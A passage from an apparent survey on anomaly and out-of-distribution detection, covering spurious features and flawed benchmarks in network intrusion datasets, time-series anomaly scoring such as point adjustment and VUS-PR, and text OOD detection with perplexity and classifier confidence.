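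The best result on each test set is also better than a user should expect, because it comes from choosing the detector after seeing its scores on the test anomalies. For EVA02-L, seven different detectors come first on at least one of the 11 older sets. Someone who picked NECO, the best detector on ImageNet-OOD, would get an FPR95 of 71.8% on Fi-ImageNet-1k instead of 65.0%. The record of 51% has the same weakness, because Rozumnyi and colleagues chose to use 20 neighbours per class after comparing results on Fi-ImageNet-1k. The list of these neighbours has an average FPR95 of 40.4% on iNaturalist plants across eight vision-language models, compared with 1.2% for the dictionary list.

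A safer procedure is to choose the detector and its settings on one group of anomalies and report results on another group, with different classes and a different source. Users can also photograph known objects with the same camera and lighting used for the anomalies. If these pictures score as high as the anomalies, the detector is responding to the camera or lighting.

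## Network traffic: intrusion detectors that learn the test bed

An intrusion detection system monitors a computer network for attacks. Signature-based systems look for traces of known attacks. Anomaly-based systems build a profile of normal traffic, such as the usual number of packets in ten seconds, and raise an alarm when traffic departs from it, so in principle they can also catch unknown attacks.

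Many detectors analyze flows. A flow is the set of packets that pass between the same two addresses and ports, using the same protocol, within a certain time. (A port is a number that identifies a program or service on a machine.) Software summarizes each flow as a row of numbers, such as its duration and average packet size.

Much of the research on intrusion detection trains a supervised classifier on labelled attacks and tests it on more examples of the same attacks. Such a classifier is not an anomaly detector, and a good score doesn't show that it would detect a new kind of attack. But anomaly detectors use the same datasets, and most of the evidence about spurious features in those datasets comes from classifiers.

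### How a test bed marks its attacks

Real traffic is private, and it is hard to tell which parts of it are attacks. Researchers therefore usually generate their own, as *Bad Design Smells in Benchmark NIDS Datasets* (Flood, Engelen and colleagues, 2024) describes. Scripts run ordinary activity and attacks on a test bed of virtual machines, and software records the traffic. CICIDS2017, one of the most cited datasets, has 14 types of attack recorded over five days, according to *Towards Reproducible Network Traffic Analysis* (2022). Its creators labelled a flow as an attack if it ran between an attacker's address and a victim's during the attack's time window.

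A model that has the addresses and times can therefore reproduce the labels without using anything else about the traffic. A less obvious cue is the time-to-live value, a counter in every packet that each router lowers by one. Operating systems start it at different numbers. In UNSW-NB15, another popular dataset, the attacked machines ran a different mix of operating systems from the machines that received normal traffic. Flood and colleagues found that the time-to-live and protocol features alone separate attacks from normal traffic with 98% accuracy.

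Some cues help a classifier more than an anomaly detector. All the denial-of-service attacks in CICIDS2017 target the same web page, so in 97% of these flows the server's reply is within 1% of 11,595 bytes, a size that no normal flow has. A classifier can learn this number, but a detector that measures distance from the average will not flag it if normal replies are both smaller and larger. An unfamiliar time-to-live value could raise an attack's anomaly score, but it would also raise the score of traffic from a harmless new laptop.

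### A boxplot against an ensemble of autoencoders

*Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (Arp, Quiring and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 30 papers from the four leading security conferences for ten common pitfalls. Every paper had at least three. Sampling bias was at least partly present in 90% of the papers and data snooping in 73%. Data snooping means that training uses information that would not be available in practice. The reviewers found spurious correlations in 20% of the papers. The true share may be higher, because they often could not judge papers that did not try to explain their models' decisions.

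They also tested Kitsune, a true anomaly detector. It computes 115 features for each packet and passes them to 12 autoencoders. A final autoencoder uses their reconstruction errors to produce the anomaly score. The test data, published with Kitsune, was a 119-minute recording of a Wi-Fi network with three PCs and nine smart devices, in which the Mirai malware starts to spread after 74 minutes.

For comparison, Arp and colleagues used the boxplot rule, which is also an anomaly detector. It counts the packets in a sliding ten-second window and compares the count with two thresholds from a stretch of clean traffic:

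$$\tau_{\text{low}} = Q_1 - 1.5\,(Q_3 - Q_1), \qquad \tau_{\text{high}} = Q_3 + 1.5\,(Q_3 - Q_1),$$

where a quarter of the clean counts lie below $Q_1$ and a quarter above $Q_3$. Packets in a window outside these limits count as malicious. All figures in the table are percentages.

| Detector | AUROC | Attack packets caught, 0.1% false alarms | Attack packets caught, no false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
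| Kitsune | 96.8 | 88.2 | 87.3 |
| Boxplot rule | 99.8 | 99.6 | 99.6 |

The simple rule works because the infection changes the packet rate greatly. Suppose $Q_1$ is 800 packets and $Q_3$ is 1,000, which puts the thresholds at 500 and 1,300. The rule would easily flag a window with 5,000 packets. If the malware had added only 100 packets to a typical window of 900, the count would have stayed well within the thresholds. Arp and colleagues expect real infections to make up a tiny share of traffic.

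The rule's main weakness is that it gives every packet in a window the same verdict, so it would falsely flag normal packets sent during the attack. The recording doesn't reveal this weakness because normal activity appears to stop when the attack begins, which makes Arp and colleagues suspect that somebody merged separate recordings. On this recording, flagging every packet after minute 74 would work about as well as the rule.

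Arp and colleagues argue that results on this recording can't justify Kitsune's complexity. They do not claim that the boxplot rule would catch Mirai in practice, or that Kitsune cannot detect other attacks. The result also doesn't show which features Kitsune relies on, since a simple detector can outperform a complex one even if the two use different features.

### What the CICIDS2017 labels contain

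In *Troubleshooting an Intrusion Detection Dataset*, Engelen, Rimmer and Joosen compared the CICIDS2017 flows with the recorded packets. An ordinary internet connection ends when both sides have signalled that they are finished. The dataset's software closed the flow at the first signal, so the last few packets became a separate flow with the same label. These leftovers make up 25.9% of the dataset. They contain none of the attack itself, but a random forest (a supervised classifier made of many decision trees) could still distinguish the leftovers of different attacks by features such as header length. These features reflect the tools that produced the traffic.

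Labelling by address and time also marked many failed connections as attacks. In the "Bot" class, infected machines tried to contact their controller, which rejected two out of three attempts. The random forest learned to recognise these flows by their reset packets, which refuse or abort a connection. Engelen and colleagues rebuilt the flows and relabelled attack flows as normal if the attacker sent no data in them. The table gives the random forest's F1 before and after these changes.

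| Class | Original flows | Original F1 | Corrected flows | Corrected F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bot | 1,956 | 0.60 | 738 | 0.99 |
| Web, password guessing | 1,507 | 0.77 | 151 | 0.95 |
| Web, cross-site scripting | 652 | 0.18 | 27 | 0.79 |

Overall accuracy was 0.99 both times. Bot flows make up 0.07% of the original dataset, so a classifier could get every one wrong and lose only 0.07 percentage points of accuracy. The last row of the table is very uncertain, because a quarter of its 27 flows is only about seven to test on.

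The classifier may have scored 0.99 on Bot without learning what botnet traffic looks like. After the correction, the rejected attempts counted as normal, so the absence of reset packets, rather than their presence, became an important sign of a Bot flow.

A later audit, *Errors in the CICIDS2017 dataset and the significant differences in detection performances*, reports further flaws in the labels and the recorded traffic. Liu, Engelen and colleagues (2022) extended the work to the larger successor, CSE-CIC-IDS2018, in *Error Prevalence in NIDS datasets*. Other datasets are also affected. *Network Intrusion Datasets* (2025) describes labelling by time and address as the common method, and notes that the timestamps in some datasets disagree with the documentation.

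Flood and colleagues examined more than 65 attack classes in seven datasets. In one test, they trained a random forest to separate an attack from normal traffic using a single feature. For nine of the 12 CICIDS2017 classes with a result, the best feature gave an F1 of at least 0.96. In their work, a random forest with three features also matched the 99.7% accuracy of LUCID, a neural network that classifies denial-of-service traffic from 100 values per flow.

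Duplicate flows make the scores even less informative. *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (2026) starts from a corrected release of CICIDS2017 and removes exact duplicates and flows with conflicting labels, which leaves 7,695 port scans, compared with 159,023 in the corrected version by Engelen and colleagues. If a flow has 20 identical copies and a random quarter of the data goes into the test set, any copy in the test set almost certainly has an identical one in the training set.

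### When the clock gives away a new attack

CADE is closer to the OOD detectors in the earlier cases. It trains on normal traffic and two labelled types of attack, then must flag a third type as unfamiliar. Its original test on CSE-CIC-IDS2018 included the timestamp as a feature. Each attack ran in its own short time window, so a type missing from training also had unfamiliar timestamps.

Flood and colleagues repeated the test with and without the timestamp, on the original data and on a corrected version. The table gives F1.

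| Unseen attack | Original, with timestamp | Original, without | Corrected, with timestamp | Corrected, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Password guessing over SSH | 0.87 | 0.12 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| Denial of service (Hulk) | 1.00 | 0.76 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Infiltration | 1.00 | 0.05 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

On the corrected data, CADE detects two of the three attacks almost perfectly without the timestamp. Flood and colleagues write that performance is severely degraded in every set-up except the original one, but this is true only for the third attack, SSH.

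The Infiltration class shows how a spurious feature can hide bad labels. In the original data, this class includes copies of normal flows and omits whole stages of the attack. A detector can predict these labels from the time of each flow, because the creators used time to assign them, but not from the traffic itself. With corrected labels, a detector can identify the class from the traffic alone.

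### Shortcuts in encrypted traffic

Encryption hides packet contents, so classifiers of encrypted traffic depend on headers and timing. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Bias in the Shadows*, searched 19 public datasets for shortcuts in three tasks: identifying activities or apps behind a VPN, malware, and encrypted apps. They tested only supervised classifiers.

Their method, BiasSeeker, ranks every packet field by how much it reveals about the label. Mutual information $I(X;Y)$ measures how much knowing a field $X$ reduces uncertainty about the label $Y$, but it overrates fields with many different values. They therefore use adjusted mutual information,

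$$\mathrm{AMI}(X,Y) = \frac{I(X;Y) - \mathbb{E}[I(X;Y)]}{\max\{H(X), H(Y)\} - \mathbb{E}[I(X;Y)]},$$

where $H$ is entropy and $\mathbb{E}[I]$ is the average mutual information after shuffling the labels at random. Take eight packets, four from each of two apps. An address that is always the same for one app and different for the other has 1 bit of mutual information with the label. So does a serial number unique to each packet, since any list of eight unique numbers "predicts" eight labels. Shuffling lowers the address's mutual information to 0.11 bits on average but leaves the serial number's at 1 bit. The AMI is therefore 1 for the address and 0 for the serial number.

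A person then inspects the top-ranked fields and sorts the suspicious ones into three kinds. Identifiers, such as addresses, ports and server names, can reveal the label directly. Sequence numbers and timestamps start from an arbitrary value in each session, so only their differences are informative about the traffic. Fields such as the time-to-live and window size (how much data a machine is ready to receive) reflect the network more than the app.

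To check the last kind, Wang and colleagues compared the same apps on a stable 100-megabit network and on a 10-megabit network with delays and lost packets. The Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two networks' distributions, where 0 means identical, was 2.36 for window size and 0.06 for packet length. A classifier that relies on window size could therefore fail when the same app runs on a slower connection.

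They then replaced groups of fields with zeros. The table gives the accuracy in percent of NetMamba, a pretrained neural network for traffic.

| Dataset | All fields | No addresses or ports | No server name | No sequence numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CrossNet2021 (apps) | 94.7 | 92.1 | 92.9 | 93.6 |
| CSTNET-TLS1.3 (apps) | 98.9 | 97.3 | 98.6 | 98.3 |
| ISCXVPN2016 (VPN) | 88.5 | 83.1 | 88.6 | 88.4 |
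| SurfsharkVPN (VPN) | 96.2 | 94.1 | 97.8 | 85.7 |
| USTC-TFC2016 (malware) | 98.0 | 96.6 | 98.4 | 98.6 |
| Ransomware (malware) | 39.1 | 28.7 | 37.9 | 41.4 |

Removing the addresses and ports was the only change that lowered accuracy on every dataset. Wang and colleagues write that removing the server name also lowered it on every dataset, but accuracy rose slightly on three of the six.

The SurfsharkVPN result also shows that ranking fields by AMI can miss a shortcut. Wang and colleagues conclude that sequence numbers are not strong shortcuts in the VPN datasets, because absolute and relative sequence numbers had similar AMI. But NetMamba lost 10.5 points on SurfsharkVPN without sequence numbers, and 9.2 points when it received only the differences between successive numbers. The differences preserve the information about packet length, so most of the loss must come from removing the arbitrary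 starting values. A decision tree lost only 1.4 and 0.5 points under the same two changes.

The small losses elsewhere are hard to interpret because each test removed only one group of fields. The classifier may have learned something real about the traffic, or it may have switched to another shortcut. Training and test flows also came from the same recordings, so any remaining cue would appear in both.

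### The closed world

Sommer and Paxson (2010), in *Outside the Closed World*, argued that anomaly detection is poorly suited to finding intrusions because machine learning is better at recognising more of what it has seen than at finding something new. A spam filter trains on examples of both spam and ordinary mail, whereas an anomaly detector relies on its training data covering everything normal, an assumption they called a closed world.

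Network traffic rarely satisfies that assumption, because its volume and mix vary enormously even over short periods. An analyst has to spend time on each false alarm, and because attacks are rare, most alarms are false. An alarm also shows only that something is unusual, so the analyst must work out whether it is harmful. Sommer and Paxson also pointed out that researchers had hardly any realistic public data for testing their detectors.

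Explanation methods have since made the alarms easier to interpret by showing which fields raised a score, and Arp and colleagues recommend them for finding spurious correlations. But an analyst still can't tell from them whether an unusual flow is an attack. More data is now available, but the newer datasets are mostly scripted too. Flood and colleagues reviewed 38 papers that use them and found that few included any inspection of the raw packets, and none mentioned that some of the recorded attacks had failed.

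The objections about variety in traffic and the consequences of errors remain largely unanswered, because a test bed with a handful of machines has little of the variety that causes false alarms. These objections matter less for narrow tasks, which Sommer and Paxson recommended. For example, a thermostat that contacts only one server has much simpler normal traffic than an office network.

### Checks that expose the test bed

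The easiest check is to remove suspect fields and retrain. Engelen and colleagues would drop the addresses, source port and timestamp from any flow-based detector, and consider the destination port debatable. But other fields can carry the same information as the ones removed. Without the address, a detector may still recognise the attacker's machine by its time-to-live value.

Testing on another network is more demanding. Flood and colleagues recommend drawing training and test attacks from different classes or datasets. In their example, one feature, the initial window size, identified a denial-of-service attack almost perfectly in CSE-CIC-IDS2018 but did not correctly identify any flows of the same attack in CICIDS2017.

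A supervised classifier can be moved to the second network unchanged, but an anomaly detector must first be retrained on that network's normal traffic, or it may flag all the traffic there as unfamiliar. The fair test is to retrain the detector with the same features and settings, and measure both missed attacks and false alarms on the second network.

Splitting by time means training on earlier traffic and testing on later traffic, which helps keep near-identical flows from the same attack from appearing in both sets. It also exposes a detector that relies on timestamps, because later normal traffic has new timestamps and sets off false alarms. This second check only works if the later period contains normal traffic, and the Mirai recording appears to have almost none after the attack begins.

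Flood and colleagues also recommend that datasets include normal use of the service under attack, ideally with some of it coming from the attacker's machine during the attack. If normal traffic from that machine scores as high as the attack, the detector has learned to recognise the machine or the time of the attack.

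## Time series: benchmarks and scores that reward trivial detectors

The boxplot rule that outperformed Kitsune monitored a time series, the number of packets in each ten-second window. A time series is a sequence of measurements in order of time, such as a pump's pressure, a server's memory use or a patient's pulse. An anomaly can be a single odd value, or a stretch of values that are individually ordinary but form an unusual pattern. Many standard benchmarks for detecting such anomalies can be solved with a rule about as simple as the boxplot, and random numbers get top scores under one popular scoring method.

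### Forecasts, reconstructions and nearest matches

A forecasting detector predicts each value $x_t$ from the values before it and uses the squared error, $s(t) = (x_t - \hat x_t)^2$, as the anomaly score. A reconstruction detector compresses a window of consecutive values and rebuilds it, as an autoencoder does with an image. Both rely on anomalies being harder to predict or rebuild than normal data.

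The third approach compares each window of $m$ values with every other window in the series and keeps the distance to the closest match:

$$s(i) = \min_{|i-j| \ge m} \lVert z(x_i, \dots, x_{i+m-1}) - z(x_j, \dots, x_{j+m-1}) \rVert.$$

The condition $|i - j| \ge m$ stops a window from matching one that overlaps it. A normal heartbeat has hundreds of near-copies in the same recording, whereas an abnormal one may have none, so the distance to its nearest match is large. But if the same fault happens twice, each occurrence matches the other and both get low scores.

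The function $z$ rescales each window to mean 0 and variance 1. This makes (1, 2, 1) and (10, 20, 10) identical, so the detector misses a tenfold rise in pressure if the shape stays the same. As with the columns of a table, somebody has to decide whether the size of the signal is a core feature.

### One line of code

Wu and Keogh (2020), in *Current Time Series Anomaly Detection Benchmarks are Flawed*, call a test series trivial if a single line of MATLAB can find its anomalies using only basic operations such as means and differences. For the benchmark published by Yahoo, the line was usually a version of

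$$|x_t - x_{t-1}| > u\,\text{mean}_k + c\,\text{std}_k + b,$$

where $\text{mean}_k$ and $\text{std}_k$ are the moving average and standard deviation of the left-hand side over $k$ points, and $u$ is 0 or 1. It flags a value that jumps too far from the previous one. In 193 of the 367 series, a constant $b$ was enough on the right-hand side.

| Benchmark | Share solved with one line |
|---|---|
| Yahoo, all series | 316 of 367 (86.1%) |
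| Yahoo, real traffic only | 44 of 67 (65.7%) |
| OMNI (server machines) | most of 28 |
| Numenta (taxi demand, server load and others) | most |
| NASA (spacecraft) | roughly 90% |

Only the Yahoo figures are counts. The NASA figure follows from Wu and Keogh's remark that perhaps 10% of the NASA examples are even mildly challenging. In about half of the NASA examples, the anomaly differs from the normal values by many orders of magnitude.

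Wu and Keogh searched for the best $k$, $c$ and $b$ separately for each series, using its labels, so the 86.1% is not the score of a usable detector. It does show that some threshold on the jumps separates the anomalies from everything else. Finding the same anomalies with a complex network therefore doesn't show that the network can find harder ones.

A jump isn't necessarily a spurious feature, since a sensor that suddenly drops out really is faulty. For this reason, Liu and Paparrizos (2024) argue in *The Elephant in the Room* that benchmarks need not discard trivial series, especially since sophisticated detectors sometimes fail on them.

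### Crowded anomalies, doubtful labels and the end of the series

Wu and Keogh found three other flaws. The first is that some anomalies are not rare. In three NASA series, one anomalous stretch takes up more than half of the test data, and in about a dozen more it takes up at least a third.

Labels are also inconsistent. In one recording from the Mars rover, a signal freezes three times, but only one of the freezes is labelled an anomaly. Numenta's record of New York taxi demand has five labelled anomalies, including Christmas and a blizzard. Wu and Keogh found at least seven other events equally worthy of a label, including Independence Day and a large protest. A detector that flagged only those seven would be scored as having seven false alarms and no correct detections.

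The last flaw is that anomalies tend to occur near the end of a series, because machines often run until they fail and the recording then stops. Position in the series therefore correlates with the label, but it doesn't make a value anomalous, so it is a spurious feature, like the water behind a waterbird. Suppose a series has 1,000 points and those from 901 to 950 are anomalous. A detector that uses only the time $t$ as its score ranks each anomalous point above 900 of the 950 normal ones, for an AUROC of 94.7%. If the same anomaly ran from 401 to 450, the AUROC would be 42.1%.

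A real detector can benefit from the same bias by accident. If a sensor slowly drifts away from its values in the training period, forecasting errors grow with time, and the latest points get the highest anomaly scores whether or not anything is wrong. In use, the newest measurement is always at the end of the series, so this detector would raise more and more false alarms.

### How point adjustment rewards random scores

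Suppose a pump malfunctions for 100 minutes, with one reading per minute, and a detector flags only one of those readings. That alarm would satisfy an engineer, but the detector has missed 99 of the 100 anomalous points. Point adjustment corrects for this by counting every point in an anomalous segment as detected if the detector flags at least one of them. Researchers then compute F1 from the adjusted results.

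The trouble is that one lucky hit now earns credit for the whole segment, while each false alarm still counts as a single point. Take a test series with 1,000 normal points and one segment of 100 anomalous points, and a detector that flags 3% of all points at random. The probability that it hits the segment at least once is

$$1 - 0.97^{100} \approx 95\%.$$

On average, it gets credit for 95.2 anomalous points, misses 4.8 and flags 30 normal ones. From these averages,

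$$\text{F1} = \frac{2 \times 95.2}{2 \times 95.2 + 30 + 4.8} \approx 0.85.$$

Without the adjustment, it catches 3 of the 100 points and its F1 is 0.05.

Longer segments make guessing even easier. With 1,000 anomalous and 10,000 normal points, a detector that randomly flags only 0.3% of points has the same chance of a hit and the same 30 false alarms, but its adjusted F1 is 0.96.

*Towards a Rigorous Evaluation of Time-series Anomaly Detection* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2021) tested this on five common datasets. It compared seven published deep detectors with uniform random scores and with a baseline whose score is the size of the sensor readings over 120 time steps. Each method used the threshold that produced its best result. The table shows F1 scores, and "best published" is the highest of the seven detectors' scores in each column.

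| Dataset | Random, adjusted | Best published, adjusted | Random, plain | Size of readings, plain | Best published, plain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWaT (water treatment) | 0.969 | 0.935 | 0.216 | 0.781 | 0.810 |
| WADI (water distribution) | 0.965 | 0.855 | 0.109 | 0.353 | 0.570 |
| MSL (Mars rover) | 0.931 | 0.927 | 0.190 | 0.239 | 0.217 |
| SMAP (satellite) | 0.961 | 0.942 | 0.227 | 0.229 | 0.333 |
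| SMD (servers) | 0.804 | 0.944 | 0.080 | 0.494 | 0.529 |

With point adjustment, random scores beat all seven detectors on four of the five datasets. The exception is SMD (which Wu and Keogh call OMNI), where anomalous segments average only 90 time points, compared with hundreds or thousands in the other four.

On the plain scores, too, the published detectors beat both baselines, an untrained network and the size of the readings, in only nine of the 35 combinations of detector and dataset. The two baselines scored about the same because the untrained network's output is close to zero, so its reconstruction error is roughly the size of the input. Kim and colleagues write that GDN, one of the seven detectors, exceeded the baselines on every dataset, but on MSL it scored 0.217 and both baselines scored higher.

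Some of the plain F1 scores are about the same as a detector would get by flagging every point. Anomalies make up 12.8% of SMAP's test points, so flagging every point gives an F1 of $2 \times 0.128/1.128 = 0.227$. Two of the seven detectors scored 0.227 and 0.228 on SMAP.

### Replacing point adjustment

Kim and colleagues propose adjusting a segment only if the detector flags more than K% of it. With K at 20, the random detector in the example would have to flag about a fifth of all points to have a fair chance of reaching that threshold. That would cause about 200 false alarms and limit its F1 to about 0.5. Alternatively, each segment can count as one event. The random detector then has about one hit and 30 false alarms, and its F1 falls to 0.06.

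Range-based measures also account for timing. A detector that raises its alarm two minutes late can score poorly if every point counts separately, even though labels are rarely accurate to the minute. VUS-PR, where VUS stands for "volume under the surface", puts a buffer around each anomaly and gives partial credit for high scores inside it. It averages the area under the precision-recall curve over a range of buffer widths. VUS-ROC does the same with the ROC curve. The affiliation measure uses the distance in time between alarms and anomalies.

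In synthetic tests by Liu and Paparrizos, an alarm that ended before the anomaly began still got an affiliation F1 of 0.95, and random anomaly scores got 0.70. Under VUS-PR, the same two cases got 0.13 and 0.09. Liu and Paparrizos recommend VUS-PR because it was the least sensitive to small delays and did not favour random scores.

Lyu (2026), in *Did We Actually Fix It?*, tested the new measures on the 250 series of the UCR archive, Wu and Keogh's replacement benchmark. Lyu counted a measure as failing on a series if a detector with no skill reached 90% of the best score among six real detectors, none of them deep networks. The table gives the share of series on which each measure failed, for one random attempt and for the best of several.

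| Measure | Typical random score | One attempt | Best of 10 | Best of 41 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Affiliation F1 | 0.68 | 11% | 60% | 98% |
| VUS-ROC | 0.60 | 4% | 25% | 60% |
| VUS-PR | 0.009 | 2% | 5% | 8% |
| Point adjustment with K = 20 | 0.05 | 1% | 4% | 7% |

With a single anomalous segment, a random ranking can place most of it near the top by luck, so ROC-based scores vary widely between attempts. Precision is much harder to raise by luck when only about 0.3% of the points are anomalous.

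Lyu compares the repeated attempts to trying several random seeds and reporting the best result. But he picks the best attempt separately for each series. A researcher who picks one seed for the whole benchmark would gain much less, because good and bad luck mostly cancel out over 250 series.

VUS-PR has a smaller weakness. A wider buffer enlarges the rewarded region, so random scores do better too. *Toward a Scalable and Adaptive Evaluation Measure for Time Series Anomaly Detection* (2026) proposes subtracting the score expected from a random detector, the same correction that adjusted mutual information makes for packet fields.

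### The UCR archive and TSB-AD

Wu and Keogh want researchers to abandon the Yahoo, Numenta, NASA and OMNI benchmarks. Each test series in their UCR archive has exactly one anomaly, and the detector only has to locate it, so the result is either right or wrong. A typical series has 30,000 points and a typical anomaly about 100, so a random guess would be right about once in 300 tries.

Some of the anomalies are natural and confirmed by a second source. For example, one abnormal pulse coincides with an irregular beat in an electrocardiogram recorded at the same time. Others are artificial, such as a single step of a limping person's left foot inserted at a random point in a recording of the right foot. The random placement keeps detectors from using position as a clue. But a detector always names one location per series without determining whether the series contains an anomaly, so the archive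 doesn't measure false alarms on normal series.

Liu and Paparrizos object that real series usually have several anomalies, and that the archive leaves other suspicious stretches unlabelled. Their alternative, TSB-AD, keeps old datasets but cleans them up. It has 1,070 series from 40 datasets, and 870 of the series have a single variable. According to the project page of *The Elephant in the Room*, they kept 228 of the 250 UCR series and 259 of the 367 Yahoo series.

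Their selection of series may favour existing detectors. When they split recordings with many sensors into one series per sensor, they kept only those on which at least one detector scored in the top 40%. This removes sensors that carry no sign of the anomaly, but also anomalies that no current detector can find.

The study tested 40 detectors, each tuned on series separate from the test series. The table gives results for series with a single variable. MOMENT, TimesFM and Chronos are foundation models, large networks pretrained on many time series. Sub-PCA looks for windows that depart from the main patterns of variation, and KShapeAD compares windows with typical shapes. Matrix Profile computes the distance from each window to its nearest match.

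| Detector | VUS-PR | Point-adjusted F1 | VUS-PR, UCR series | VUS-PR, Yahoo series |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sub-PCA | 0.42 | 0.56 | 0.12 | 0.14 |
| KShapeAD | 0.40 | 0.58 | 0.38 | 0.55 |
| MOMENT, fine-tuned | 0.39 | 0.65 | 0.08 | 0.25 |
| Matrix Profile | 0.35 | 0.63 | 0.34 | 0.43 |
| Convolutional network | 0.34 | 0.78 | 0.05 | 0.53 |
| TimesFM | 0.30 | 0.84 | 0.07 | 0.81 |
| Chronos | 0.27 | 0.83 | 0.07 | 0.80 |
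| Anomaly Transformer | 0.12 | 0.53 | 0.01 | 0.07 |

Simple statistical methods lead by VUS-PR, but TimesFM and Chronos are far ahead of them by point-adjusted F1. Results also differ greatly between datasets. Sub-PCA comes first on average but does poorly on both UCR and Yahoo, so its lead is little help for choosing a detector for a particular machine.

TimesFM and Chronos do best on Yahoo, where anomalies average 2.5 points long and a jump between neighbouring values usually reveals them. On UCR, where anomalies average 199 points, both models score 0.07. Liu and Paparrizos suggest that a model which predicts one value at a time from a short history detects long anomalies poorly because the anomaly soon fills the history.

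On series with several variables, the top detectors no longer differ in score. A convolutional network, two other deep networks and plain principal component analysis all have a VUS-PR of 0.31.

MOMENT's result also calls for caution because its pretraining data included anomaly detection datasets. On series held out from that pretraining, its VUS-PR fell from 0.39 to 0.14, while KShapeAD's fell from 0.40 to 0.32. Liu and Paparrizos take this as a sign of contamination. MOMENT's results vary widely between datasets, so the held-out series may also contain more of the anomalies it detects poorly.

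### Are foundation models one-liners?

In *When Foundation Models Are One-Liners*, Zhu, Carpentier and Verbeke (2026) tested five families of foundation models, including MOMENT, Chronos and TimesFM, with various model sizes and lengths of history. None performed significantly differently from two one-line rules: the variance within a moving window and the squared difference between neighbouring values.

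A large model could end up equivalent to such a rule. If it forecasts that the next value will equal the last one, its squared error is $(x_t - x_{t-1})^2$, the squared difference. If it rebuilds a window as a flat line at the window's average, its mean squared error is the window's variance. Zhu and colleagues conclude that anomalies are not consistently harder for these models to forecast or reconstruct. However, the models and the rules may flag different anomalies even when their overall performance does not differ significantly.

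Other researchers agree that the problem exists but think it can be fixed. In *Complexity- and Statistics-Guided Anomaly Detection in Time Series Foundation Models* (2026), Kim, Yoon and colleagues find that these models often reconstruct abnormal data as accurately as normal data, especially when slow changes dominate the signal. They correct the reconstruction without retraining the model, and report that their method significantly outperforms deep and statistical baselines on 23 single-variable and 17 multivariate datasets. *Normality Constraint Learning* (2026) describes another add-on, tested with ten foundation models, and includes one-line detectors among its comparisons.

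A different response is to pretrain a model specifically to detect anomalies. TimeRCD, from *Towards Foundation Models for Zero-Shot Time Series Anomaly Detection* (2025), learns from synthetic data to recognise stretches that do not fit their context. In a comparison in *Anlu* (2026), it scored 41.2% on an F1-type metric on UCR series it had not been trained on, against 13.0% for MOMENT and 8.3% for Time-MoE, a forecasting model. This suggests that Zhu and colleagues' criticism applies more to detectors that rely on forecasting or reconstruction errors than to pretrained models in general.

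The same comparison gives Time-MoE an affiliation F1 of 73.6% on UCR. That is much higher than 8.3%, but random scores typically get about 68% on the full archive.

Practice has changed only in part. *PaAno* (2026), which introduces a detector based on short patches of a series, uses TSB-AD and drops point adjustment. But *A Comprehensive Forecasting-Based Framework for Time Series Anomaly Detection* (2025) still evaluates its detectors on all 58 Numenta series, and *Graph Foundation Models Can Become Effective Multivariate Time Series Anomaly Detectors* (2026) reports results on series from MSL, SMAP and SMD. Readers can check whether the tables include a random score and a moving variance, both of which take minutes to compute. If a new detector doesn't clearly beat these baselines under the same measure, its score is not evidence that it has learned what normal data look like.

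## Text and language models: new topics mistaken for new behaviour

In a film review, words such as "dull" and "moving" express the reviewer's opinion, while words such as "actor" only indicate the subject. A restaurant review can use the same words of praise. If a detector that treats film reviews as normal flags it, the detector has detected a new topic, which may not justify an alarm. The same problem affects detectors that examine a language model's internals for signs that it reached its answer in an unusual way.

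### Background shift and semantic shift

*Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* (Arora, Huang and He, 2021) divides the features of a text into semantic features, which depend on its label, and background features, which do not. A background shift changes the topic or style, and a semantic shift typically brings in new classes. The water in Waterbirds would not count as background in this sense, because it correlates with the class.

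| Shift | Text like the training data | New text |
|---|---|---|
| Background | "The best film I have seen this year." | "The best book I have read this year." |
| Semantic | "Book me a flight to Denver on Friday." | "Can I have a voucher for a meal?" |

They compared two anomaly scores, one based on the maximum softmax probability (MSP) of a classifier, RoBERTa, and the other on a language model, GPT-2. They fine-tuned both models on the normal texts. The language model's score is perplexity, which measures how badly the model predicts each token (a word or part of a word) from the ones before it. For a text of $T$ tokens,

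$$s_{\text{PPL}}(x) = \exp\Big(-\frac1T \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})\Big).$$

If the model gives every token a probability of 1/20, the perplexity is 20. Without the division by $T$, long texts would look anomalous just because of their length. When Arora and colleagues used the plain sum with long film reviews as the normal data, reviews of one or two sentences scored as more normal than the long ones nearly every time.

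Classifier confidence and perplexity should respond to different shifts. Background features do not help predict the label, so an ideal classifier ignores them and its confidence stays the same when they change. Perplexity, however, depends on every word. The table gives AUROC in percent for six of the 14 main comparisons. In MNLI and RTE, the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another.

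| Normal texts | OOD texts | Shift | Perplexity | MSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five categories of news | 36 other categories | Semantic | 60.2 | 78.9 |
| Four classes of Wikipedia text | Ten other classes | Semantic | 75.4 | 88.8 |
| Short film reviews (SST-2) | Long film reviews (IMDB) | Background | 97.9 | 66.2 |
| Short film reviews (SST-2) | Reviews of businesses (Yelp) | Background | 98.7 | 57.5 |
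| Long film reviews (IMDB) | Reviews of businesses (Yelp) | Background | 77.9 | 67.1 |
| MNLI | RTE | Background | 68.0 | 76.5 |

Perplexity did better on 11 of the 12 background shifts, all except the one in the last row. The evidence that MSP does better on semantic shifts is weaker because it comes from only two comparisons. On the Wikipedia texts, perplexity did slightly better by another measure, the share of normal texts flagged when the detector catches 95% of the OOD texts.

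Perplexity's 98.7% on Yelp is useful only for detecting new topics. The classifier trained on short film reviews correctly classified 94.4% of the Yelp reviews, compared with 93.8% of its own test reviews. If the aim is to catch texts the classifier might get wrong, nearly all the alarms would be false.

Both scores also have weaknesses familiar from images. One test set adds "and true is true" five times to MNLI texts. Because repetition is easy to predict, these texts had lower perplexity than the originals and so appeared more normal, giving an AUROC of 19.6%. Generative image models similarly assign high likelihood to plain surfaces. Another set, HANS, pairs sentences that share most of their words although the second does not follow from the first, such as "The lawyer thanked the judge" and "The judge thanked the lawyer". A classifier that has learned to treat shared words as a sign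 that one sentence follows from the other is confidently wrong on these pairs, and MSP's AUROC was only 55.0%. Perplexity reached 98.3%, but probably because HANS sentences come from a few templates, not because perplexity reflects the faulty inference.

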